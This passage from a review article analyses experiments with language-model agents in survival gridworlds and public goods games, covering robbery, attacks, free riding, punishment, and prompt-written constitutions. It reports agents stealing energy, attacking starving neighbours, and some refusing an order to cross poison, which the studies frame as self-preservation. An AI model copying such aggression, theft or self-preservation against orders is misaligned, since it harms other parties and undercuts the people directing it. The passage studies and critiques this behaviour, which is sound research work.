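Scarcity thus reliably leads to over-harvesting, at least in agents that can't talk to one another, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for theft. GPT-4o agents attacked on maps with food, *TerraLingua*'s agents fought more when food was plentiful, and most of the models in the two-agent trials didn't attack even when facing certain starvation.

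### What the prompt says about the situation

One added sentence may have changed what happened in the two-agent trials. Among the three models that ever attacked, the "game" sentence reduced attacks from 11 trials in 18 to 4 in 18 (p ≈ 0.04 if the models are pooled). Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change at all, so this is weak evidence for a general effect. (The article's text describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only under the ordinary prompt, but its table of results has this the other way round.)

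Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response as a sign that its attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. This assumes that a model would attack more if it saw itself as a player. The sentence might instead have prompted fair play or made the situation look like a test. GPT-4o mini also shared energy in three trials with the sentence and in none without it, which would fit either of these explanations. More trials would show whether the effect is real, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

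Descriptions of other agents can matter at least as much. Mosquera and colleagues placed three agents in Commons Harvest, the apple-gathering game, with GPT-4 choosing their actions. Agents could attack each other, which removed the target for five steps, but they couldn't steal apples that others had collected. In one set of runs, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the apples, and they told Pedro to behave that way. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, compared with about half if they had chosen targets at random.

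This comes close to punishment, since the attackers gave up time to stop somebody who harmed the group. But the warning came before the game began. The runs don't show whether the agents would have found out that Pedro was overusing the trees, or whether they would have stopped attacking him if he had used them less.

Mosquera and colleagues also assigned personalities to some agents. Those told to be cooperative attacked least and, to the researchers' surprise, collected the fewest apples. Agents with no assigned personality collected the most, followed by selfish ones. The cooperative agents seem to have understood cooperation as never attacking anyone, even an agent that was stripping the trees. The instruction affected their harvesting less than their treatment of other agents, since they were about as likely as the others to go for the last apple on a tree.

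Longer instructions did not always strengthen the behaviour they described. Agents told only to be selfish attacked often, but those also given a definition of selfish behaviour in this game attacked less and explored more. Mosquera and colleagues could not explain why.

In the extreme version of *Survival Games*, where the robot starts with nothing, adding an ethical instruction to the prompt reduced the number of wrongdoing labels to zero. When Chen and colleagues used adversarial prompts, all four models they tested broke moral rules far more often.

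### Robbery by instruction, and a ruler

Prompts had their most obvious effect in Dai and colleagues' simulation of Hobbes's argument. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. There is no map, and each day an agent can farm, propose a trade, donate, or try to rob another agent of food or land.

Farming produces plenty of food, although the researchers describe this as a state of scarcity. A day's work yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on average. Only one of its harvests in ten would fail to cover a day's needs. The agents still spent 39% of their actions on robbery before a ruler emerged.

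The prompt accounts for much of the robbery. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred and not restrained by ethics, that successful robbery would raise their social position but farming would not, and that they must rob if they had less than 1 unit of food. Since robbery was part of their instructions, it is hard to say the agents discovered it themselves.

When the model was restricted to its most probable words (a "top-p" setting of 0.5), the agents only robbed or resisted robbery. Robbery was evidently the most likely response to this prompt, and agents needed some randomness to try anything else. With the setting close to its maximum, some answers became nonsensical. One agent chose to "inherit" land from its previous self, which was not among the options. By contrast, changing the aggressiveness score in an agent's prompt had little effect on how often agents robbed.

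The victim of a robbery can fight back or concede. Strength affects who wins a fight, but the agents are so similar that most fights are close to even. An agent whose strength exceeds its opponent's by 0.28, a typical difference, wins 57% of the time. An agent that concedes becomes the robber's permanent subordinate and expects protection in return. Its own subordinates come with it, so these relationships can merge into a pyramid with one agent at the top. Dai and colleagues call this stage the commonwealth. The run they describe in detail reached it on day 21.

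| Share of all actions, average of 85 runs | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |

The large fall in robbery is what Hobbes would have predicted, but it isn't clear that fear of the ruler caused it. Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace by punishing people, and agents in this simulation have no action for punishing. The rules and prompts caused some of the fall. Subordinates could not resist their superior, so resisted robberies had to fall once everyone had a superior. The prompt also stated that robbing one's own subordinates brings no fame, which removed one of the ruler's main reasons to rob, and it described a superior who punishes cheating in trade. The simulation shows that agents following these instructions can settle into a hierarchy. It is much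 weaker evidence about whether agents without them would rob one another or submit to anyone.

Zhou and colleagues also assigned dispositions, but varied them between agents. Each run began with two agents of each of four types. "Universal" agents cared about everybody, "reciprocal" ones about those who cared in return, "kin-focused" ones about their families, and selfish ones about themselves. The researchers state that each agent's conduct follows from its instructions. They wanted to learn which type would last.

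| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The figures count the runs in which a type still had living members after 80 steps. Selfish agents lasted in 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. When the types were hidden, the others soon identified selfish agents by their aggression, and no selfish agents survived. Aggression evidently didn't help an agent for long in this world, where hunting large animals required partners and an agent with a bad reputation could not find any. Most settings had only four runs, so the ranking of the other three types could easily change.

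### The model behind the agent

The differences between models in the two-agent trials are larger than any effect of framing. They don't correspond to model size or developer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the larger versions in their families and never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, while its later GPT-4.1 attacked in none.

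A stronger tendency toward self-preservation might explain why some models attack. Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami allows a rough check. They told single agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal strip of poison.

| Model | Obeyed the order to cross the poison | Attacked a neighbour when starving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 0% |
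| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o avoided the poison and robbed its neighbour, as the survival-instinct explanation would predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided the poison just as often but gave its energy away when food ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time and still attacked half of its neighbours. If these models have anything like a survival instinct, it doesn't explain which of them kill. They may differ in how readily they treat killing as an acceptable option, which probably depends on how their developers trained them, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

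A model's behaviour in one world is also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o robots committed no violations in the ordinary runs. The prompt in those runs described a loyal servant who had food, while the prompt in the two-agent trials gave the agent no role and almost no energy.

Language-model agents attack less often than some reinforcement-learning agents. Mosquera and colleagues put two of their language-model agents in Commons Harvest with two bots that had learned to harvest greedily. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the language-model agents were more than twice as likely to hit their target. The bots fired whenever they could see no apples, even with nobody in front of them. They also earned more reward on average, mainly because they went straight for every apple in view while the language-model agents spent time exploring.

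Developers have since replaced most of the models in these comparisons, including GPT-4o, which produced the most striking result. Zhou and colleagues repeated their baseline simulation with the newer Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 and found that the same moral type usually came out ahead, but this finding concerns which agents survived, not how often they attacked.

### Memory and shared records

Dai and colleagues found signs that agents who remember their fights learn whom to avoid, but also that robbery works. Their agents normally remember the last 30 events. They waited longer before trying another robbery when the last victim had resisted than when the victim had accepted it. When agents remembered only the latest day, they kept robbing until they had used up their resources, and the group took more than 90 days on average to unite under one ruler. Across 83 runs, longer memory was loosely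 correlated with a faster transition to one ruler (r = −0.38).

The prompt also shaped this result. In it, the researchers told victims that conceding makes sense only after they have lost many times to the same robber. An agent that remembers only one day can't meet that condition, so it has little reason to submit. In another variation, the researchers erased an agent's memory whenever it became a subordinate or a superior. The agents then robbed less, both before and after the commonwealth formed, but took 36 days to form it instead of 21. The effect of forgetting on violence therefore depends on what agents forget and when.

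In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, memory helped agents act according to their assigned moral types. A language model that read each agent's record could infer its type 89% of the time, but only 78% when the researchers removed the agents' memory. Removing planning or self-checking caused smaller drops. If memory helps agents act on their instructions, it should make them more consistently selfish or generous, depending on their assigned type.

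*TerraLingua* tests a different kind of memory, the notes that agents leave on the map. In one condition, agents could write notes but could not see any. Aggression was higher than in any other condition, at about 12 labels per 100 agents, and agents helped each other less. Groups split into more, smaller communities. The authors argue that shared notes give agents a stable basis for cooperation, and these results are consistent with that. But even the highest rate of aggression was low, and the populations that could not see notes survived longest, for 2,251 steps on average.

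One exchange early in a run shows how such notes can enter a dispute. An agent called being11 announced that it was taking another 5 units of energy from being14 and "observing results". Being14 took energy in return, called it self-defence, and warned that it would defend itself again. Being11 then wrote a note describing the exchange as mutual energy theft and moved north to avoid further conflict. The agents disagreed about whether being14 had committed theft, but the simulation has only one action for taking energy, so the program handled both cases in the same way.

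## Whether language-model agents pay to punish free riders

In a public goods game, punishment is easier to tell from plain aggression than in most gridworlds, because an agent gains nothing directly by paying to reduce another's tokens. Researchers can measure how much agents spend on punishment, whether they aim it at free riders, and whether the group contributes more. The Boston students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment paid to punish, mostly targeted free riders, and contributed more. Language-model agents often do only one of these things.

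### Few punishments, and few free riders to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let their agents choose, as Gürerk's players did, between a sanctioning institution and a group without sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played together for 15 rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round (estimate) |
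|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | Almost none by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
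| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, the others from five.

The last column is a rough estimate from the reported payoffs. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, so without punishment they would have earned about 51.2 a round. They earned 46.8, which is 4.4 less, and 1.1 punishment tokens per agent would account for the difference.

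Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models strongly prefer rewards to punishment, and they doubt whether the models understand deterrence. The ratio of punishments to rewards is weak evidence for this. No agent running Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 or either version of GPT-4o ever free rode, so those groups had almost no free riders to deter. The ratio also falls when agents give more rewards, even if they punish just as much. If the ratio counts tokens, each Llama agent gave away about 18 reward tokens a round, nearly its whole allowance of 20, and spent almost as much on punishment as an o3-mini agent at medium effort, whose ratio was about twelve times as high.

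The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, free rode more, but they may not be a better test of punishment. Members of the sanctioning institution can't punish outsiders, and most of these models' free riders may have been outside it. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, agents chose the group without sanctions 31 times out of 105 and free rode 31 times. For o1-preview the counts were 55 and 54. For o1-mini, which had five runs, the shares were 72% and 69%. These totals don't prove that the free riders were the agents outside the institution, but one o1-mini agent said it contributed nothing because there were no sanctions. Even o1-preview's ratio of 0.08 may mean only that its free riders had chosen the group without sanctions.

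The models differ more clearly in their choice of group. Most of Gürerk's players avoided the group with sanctions at first. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it over 97% of the time on average across the whole game, so they must have chosen it almost from the start. The o1-mini agents increasingly left it. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the agents' explanations. It classified 37% of o1-mini's reasons for choosing a group as a wish to avoid risk and 27% as a wish to avoid complexity. Among the models whose cooperation held up, the figures were 6% and under 1%. An agent's explanation may not be the cause of its choice.

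The researchers ran these games between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of the models. The results, including the free riding by reasoning models, may not hold for current models.

### When there is certainly an offender

GPT-4o hardly punished at all in that game, but it punished far more often in another. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player who could share $10 with a partner. The experimenter would triple whatever the player sent, but the researchers had programmed the player to send nothing. The watching agent had lost nothing, but could pay $2 to take $6 from the player. When agents had no assigned personality, 100% of them paid.

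This contrast supports the idea that GPT-4o agents didn't punish in the public goods game because there were no free riders. But the two games also differed in other ways. Agents in the second game could not give rewards instead, and punishing could earn them a good reputation because they then played with a stranger who might know what they had done.

Cross and colleagues tried to reproduce an experiment with people, some of whom do not punish, so they gave the agents backgrounds and personality traits and had each agent consider what kind of person its partner was. Of these agents, 64.8% punished when the stranger would learn of it and 48.9% when nobody would. The researchers attribute the difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to moral motives.

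The drop is more informative than either rate because the same kinds of agents played under both conditions, so being observed evidently affected how often they punished. But every agent punished before it was given a personality, so the 48.9% rate depends on which personalities the researchers supplied and is weak evidence of GPT-4o's own inclination. Cross and colleagues offer the result as a prediction about people, to be tested with human players.

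A good reputation did not make punishment profitable in these games. Strangers sent 50% of their money to agents that had punished and 41% to those that had not, but the punishers also returned more of what they received (55% versus 45%). On these averages, both groups kept an amount equal to about two thirds of the stranger's starting money, and the punishers were still $2 worse off. An agent could have done better by punishing only to look trustworthy and then keeping the stranger's money.

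### Agents told to punish

Some experiments write punishment into the agents' instructions. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested whether the strategies in Boyd and Richerson's model would spread among agents running Llama-3-70B. Eight agents ate at two tables of four and split each table's bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal was free riding, because the others paid most of the extra cost. Each agent's prompt gave it one of four strategies:

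- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who doesn't.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both those who don't and those who fail to punish.

The agents followed their strategies 100% of the time when ordering and almost as reliably when punishing. This shows that they could understand a rule about punishment, including the moralist's rule about punishing non-punishers, but not that they would have punished without being told to.

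After each meal, an agent could switch to the strategy of another agent chosen at random. A formula set the probability:

chance of switching = 1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score))

An agent that is 3 points behind switches 95% of the time, so a single fine can change an agent's strategy. The researchers tried two starting populations, one with two reluctant cooperators and one with three, and ran each combination once for ten meals.

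| Fine for the target : cost to the punisher | Two reluctant cooperators at the start | Three reluctant cooperators at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 : 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | Moralists took over |
| 6 : 1 | Moralists took over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

The top row is the simulation result that comes closest to showing what the model would do unprompted. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the fines the model chose were too mild to make free riding unprofitable. But a reluctant cooperator always orders the cheap meal after being fined, so a population of reluctant cooperators may still cooperate.

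In the other rows, costly fines drove out the reluctant strategy, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts. Moralists and cooperator-punishers behave identically once everyone left is willing to punish, so chance probably decided which became more common. The researchers supplied the strategies and used a formula to spread them, so the match supports the theory less than it seems to.

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave agents more freedom over when to punish. Each of seven GPT-4 agents could take a test honestly, earning 50 points on average, or cheat and earn about 30 more. The agents all learned who had cheated, then took turns talking. An agent could use its turn to give up 20 points and take 90 from another, about three times the gain from cheating.

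The prompt, which gave each agent scores out of 7 for "vengefulness" and "boldness", also had a large effect on punishment. Groups with high scores for both punished most, while groups with a low score for either consistently punished little. But across ten repetitions with high scores for both, the agents in some groups all punished one another, while those in other groups never punished at all.

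*In Search of Machine Normativity* criticizes studies that tell agents in the prompt what to care about, because they can't reveal what the models would have cared about without being told. This criticism applies fully to agents told how vengeful to be. The choice of target in Horiguchi's experiment is more informative, because the prompt did not name one.

### Whom they punish

In two of the ten repetitions, a cheater punished an honest agent that had punished another cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues concluded from the agents' explanations that the cheaters were protecting others who used the same strategy. In two other repetitions, almost every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disturbing the group's order.

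The researchers call this a metanorm, political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for a rule about enforcing another rule. Axelrod's metanorm punishes people who let cheaters off, whereas the agents punished those who punished cheaters. This resembles the harmful customs that punishment can stabilise in Boyd and Richerson's model, although a few episodes are not enough to show that the custom would have lasted. It also resembles retaliation, except that the cheater who retaliated was not the one who had been punished.

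The most direct measurements of whom agents punish come from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. Teo repeated Herrmann and colleagues' game with agents running Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

To see whom the agents punished, Teo fitted a straight line to the data:

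punishment received = constant + slope × target's contribution

The targeting slope is the change in punishment points a player can expect for each extra token it gives. The slope is negative if agents punish free riders, because those who give more receive less punishment. A slope of 0.62 means that a player who gives 10 more tokens can expect about 6 more punishment points. Teo also calculated a retaliation correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. It would be close to 1 if the agents that received the most punishment always gave the most in the next round.

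| Model size (parameters) | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models punished generous players more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Teo calls the positive slopes, where punishment rises with the target's contribution, antisocial. They don't quite match Herrmann and colleagues' definition, which compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. An agent that gave 20 tokens and punished a player who gave 15 harder than one who gave 5 would produce a positive slope without punishing anyone as generous as itself, though this would still be a strange way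 to discourage free riding.

Teo argues that the antisocial models punish by reflex, since the pattern appears in round 1, before anyone has been punished. This fits the 1.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which started by punishing low contributors and must have reversed later. The slopes also changed considerably when Teo reworded the prompt, and Teo treats them as a secondary result that needs replication.

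The near-zero correlations may not be evidence against retaliation, a common explanation for antisocial punishment among people. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions, not who was punished before or how much. An agent that sees only this prompt cannot retaliate, so the correlation would be near zero for any model.

Other experiments suggest that agents sometimes punish players who are not free riding by any ordinary standard. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, GPT-4o-mini's groups had no free riders, and 83% of contributions were 15 tokens or more, yet punishment cost those groups about 7.5 tokens per agent per round. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a DeepSeek-V3 agent punished a player for giving 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15, and described spending 1 token to remove 3 as a worthwhile investment. The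 agent did choose the lowest contributor, but a player fined after giving half of its tokens may have less reason to give next time.

### Whether groups cooperate more

Among people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round of this kind of game from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among Teo's agents, it lowered them at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Without it, the agents contributed more than people did, since their contributions did not decline over the rounds as people's do, but they were still well below the 20-token maximum, so their contributions could have risen.

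Teo also changed the prompt's name for the punishment but kept its cost and effect the same. The table gives the average contribution in the final round.

| Model size (parameters) | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
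| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when the punishment was called a "deduction". With "points", the 14-billion model's contributions fell by more than half, while with "fee" the 7-billion model's rose slightly. Harsh words did not consistently reduce contributions more than neutral ones, so Teo attributes the fall to the cost of being punished. But that cost was the same under all four names, and at three of the four model sizes, changing the name affected contributions more than introducing "deductions" did. Punishment lowered contributions fairly consistently, but the size of the fall varied.

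None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions punishment, which may explain why punishment did not work. If the agents received no other warning, the threat of fines could not have deterred them in the first round, and afterwards they could only have noticed that they were earning less than expected. Human participants in these experiments know about the punishment stage before they contribute. Teo's results may therefore show what happens when agents are fined without an explanation, rather than how they respond to a threat.

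Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents did know the rules, but every group could use sanctions, so the study has no comparison group without them. In one variation on the game, each punishment token removed 1 token instead of 3, and Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.8 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the original. At the weaker rate, the other six agents together would have had to spend 16 punishment tokens, instead of 6, to make withholding everything unprofitable. If fear of punishment had kept these agents contributing, they should have contributed less when the threat was weaker. This was a single run, and agents could still reward one another, but it suggests that the Llama agents would have contributed even without the threat of punishment.

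### A population that gained from punishment, and one that lost

The best case for punishment comes from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). It used the donor game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and a randomly chosen partner receives double that amount. Twelve agents played 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice in either role, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and could trace a short chain of earlier donations.

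After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. In some runs, donors could also spend any amount on punishment, which took twice that amount from the recipient.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
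| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

The Claude agents gained the most and punished the least, only about four times in about 7,200 encounters across five runs with two games per generation. So few punishments can't have had much direct effect. The threat of punishment might still have deterred free riding, as it does in some long-lasting human groups, and the prompt did remind agents that others might punish them.

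The higher average with punishment could also be due to luck. Without punishment, three of the five Claude populations developed strong cooperation and two did not. The successful ones had begun with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the others with 44% and 47%. When results depend this much on the first generation, one or two better starts could raise the average. More of the Claude populations did well when punishment was available, but their results still varied widely.

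Claude agents may also have had little need for costly punishment because they could penalise stingy players without spending anything, by giving them less. One tenth-generation strategy used a detailed formula to cut donations to anyone who had given less than 24%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a model that can't sustain cooperation in this way is unlikely to do better with punishment. Gemini's agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and each unit they spent destroyed two more. The rate doesn't show whether the victims had been stingy, but the population ended up poorer either way.

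These three models are also out of date, and each population contained only one of them. The comparison is still useful because all three played the same game with the same instructions. The option to punish evidently does not affect all language-model agents in the same way.

### More cooperation, less money

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports a case where agents contributed more but earned less. Four different models played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. In some trials, each could send the group one word before deciding. With the usual multiplier of 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128.

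Punishment must have caused the loss, because contributions can only increase a group's total. Each player would have earned 200 tokens over ten rounds if nobody had contributed or punished, so a group can average less than that only by destroying tokens through punishment. Assuming the contribution rate is the share of tokens that agents gave, groups without messages spent about 18 punishment tokens per player, and groups with messages spent about 39.

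Hachem Madmoun and Salem Lahlou, who ran the experiment, think that agents which signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Agents may instead have punished those who broke their word, which would also explain why contributions rose. The averages are consistent with both explanations. The prompt asked agents to decide whether punishment was a worthwhile way to enforce cooperation, which may have encouraged them to use it.

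When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier to 4, agents that could send messages contributed everything. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in a group of four a multiplier of 4 returns the full value of each token to the player who gave it, so free riding gains nothing. The average payoff of 480 tokens is also puzzling, since ten rounds of full contribution would pay each player 800 if nobody punished. Either the agents punished heavily despite full contribution, or the figures do not match the published rules, in which case the estimates for the lower multiplier are doubtful too.

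The researchers also tested a curriculum, in which agents played simpler games first. Claude Opus 4.1 summarised the lessons of each game, and the researchers added the summaries to the agents' prompts. Agents with the full curriculum averaged 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. The early games were short and rewarded selfish play, and 62% of the explanations the researchers examined showed pessimism carried over from them. One agent concluded in the first round that it should stop cooperating before the others did.

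The pessimistic groups kept paying for punishment that did not restore cooperation, and they earned less than the 200 tokens they could have had by ignoring one another. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", average earnings rose to 251 tokens, so the low earnings came from the written lessons and not from the experience of playing the earlier games. These few paragraphs of text affected the groups more than most changes to the rules of punishment have affected other groups.

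### Newer models and free riding

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write a strategy for a public goods game and two other shared-resource games, then turn it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the agent itself.

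The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude was earning more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did worse. Although the prompts introduced the selfishness, it spread because of the payoffs, since a selfish agent in a large group keeps its own tokens and barely reduces its share of the pot.

Willis and colleagues gave their agents no way to punish, and each agent saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones. Their results show that newer models can engage in the free riding that punishment is supposed to prevent. To find out whether the models would pay to prevent it, researchers would have to show the agents who the free riders are, tell them in advance that punishment is possible, and run the same groups without punishment for comparison.

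## How stated and voted rules on resource use change behaviour

A rule can change what agents do even if nobody punishes them for breaking it, because they read it in the prompt before they act. Researchers have given language-model agents four kinds of rule, which differ in how much the agents must work out for themselves.

| Kind of rule | Example | What an agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
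| General principle | Be helpful to your team | Which action would help, and when |
| Specific instruction | If you are carrying wood, deposit it now | Almost nothing |
| Numerical cap | Take no more than 10 tons this month | Whether to obey |
| Cap the agents adopt | The group votes on a limit | What the limit should be, and whether to obey |

All four are only text, so an agent can break any of them unless the program also enforces it.

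### Principles and instructions on the same map

Kumar and colleagues compared principles with instructions in their six-agent gridworld, where the Overseer removes the lowest contributor every ten turns. All the agents ran GPT-OSS-120B. Each group followed one of four lists of rules, which the researchers call constitutions:

- The adversarial constitution tells agents to attack or rob the other team whenever possible, hoard what they gather and put their own survival first.
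- The "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution is based on principles published by the AI company Anthropic. It tells agents to help their team, never attack or steal, and share accurate information.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third constitution after reading a description of the game. It allows attacks and theft only when "absolutely necessary".
- The evolved constitution came out of an automated search that began with the adversarial one. Over 30 rounds, a language model rewrote promising constitutions, and a program tested each version in two games and kept the best.

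The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires an agent to immediately deposit anything it is carrying that its team needs. The last forbids an agent from attacking or stealing unless another agent has attacked it on the same turn.

| Constitution | Attacks and thefts, share of actions | Messages and gifts, share of actions | Building projects completed | Agents alive at the end | Stability score |
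|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 33.6% | 10.2% | 26% | 0% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.0% | 62.2% | 30% | 33% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 0.6% | 54.7% | 51% | 33% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.0% | 0.9% | 91% | 33% | 0.556 |

Theft was already zero under the "harmless" rule, so the evolved constitution could not reduce it further. Despite its general name, that rule specifically bans attacking and stealing. The study shows that these agents steal when told to and refrain when forbidden. Because it has no group without a constitution, it does not show how often they would steal with no instructions about stealing.

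The exceptions in a ban seem to matter. Games with Claude's exception for necessity had about one attack or theft each, and the Overseer gives every agent a reason to plead necessity every ten turns. The evolved constitution's exception for self-defence was never used, because no agent attacked first. But a self-defence exception isn't always safe. During the search, agents under a constitution called "Aggressive Defender" escalated into full conflict, and it scored 0.05.

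The large differences are in how much the agents built. Under the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution, they spent most of their turns talking. One agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information, so it announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. Another candidate constitution, "Altruistic Helper", failed because agents kept giving resources to each other. A rule that agents must deposit resources first removes the choice between depositing them and doing something else, such as talking or giving them away.

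Kumar and colleagues conclude that asking a model to write good rules in one attempt is not enough. But they described the game to Claude without giving the scoring formula, and told it that there was no explicit winner. The model that rewrote the evolved rules was given the score, productivity and conflict rate of the version it was revising, and one of its rules includes the remark that minimising conflict "protects score". The comparison is therefore better evidence that feedback helps than that models cannot write good rules unaided.

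The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the published rules of the game. An agent gathers one unit per turn, so six agents that survived all 40 turns and only gathered would collect 240 units. The two projects need 300 units, yet the evolved groups reportedly completed 91% of them. The program must have let agents gather more at once or measured progress in some other way. Since all four constitutions ran in the same program, their ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

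### What the stability score rewards

Kumar and colleagues calculated the score in the last column as

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the average share of the two building projects that the agents completed, and V is the share of agents alive at the end. C measures conflict as the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

The Overseer removes four of the six agents whatever they do, so V can't exceed one third and the highest possible score is 0.6. A fully productive society in constant conflict, with the same third surviving, would score

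0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.40

That is well above the 0.249 scored by the peaceful "helpful, harmless, honest" groups. A society can receive the maximum conflict penalty with less theft than "constant conflict" suggests. With the Overseer's removals, the agents have at most 180 turns between them, and ten thefts, under 6% of all actions, are enough. Each of those ten lowers the score by 0.02, as much as leaving 12 units of wood out of the Shelter project, and an eleventh has no further effect. With the other weights unchanged, the weight on conflict would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.35 before the peaceful groups scored higher.

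The researchers tested other weights, and in all 27 combinations the evolved constitution beat the "helpful, harmless, honest" one, which beat the adversarial one. No set of positive weights could have changed this order, because the evolved groups matched the peaceful baseline on survival and conflict and exceeded it on productivity, while the adversarial groups were worst on all three measures. The score is a reasonable summary of these four constitutions, but a search that maximised it could select a constitution that leads to a good deal of theft if it also speeds up building.

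### When the other side has different rules

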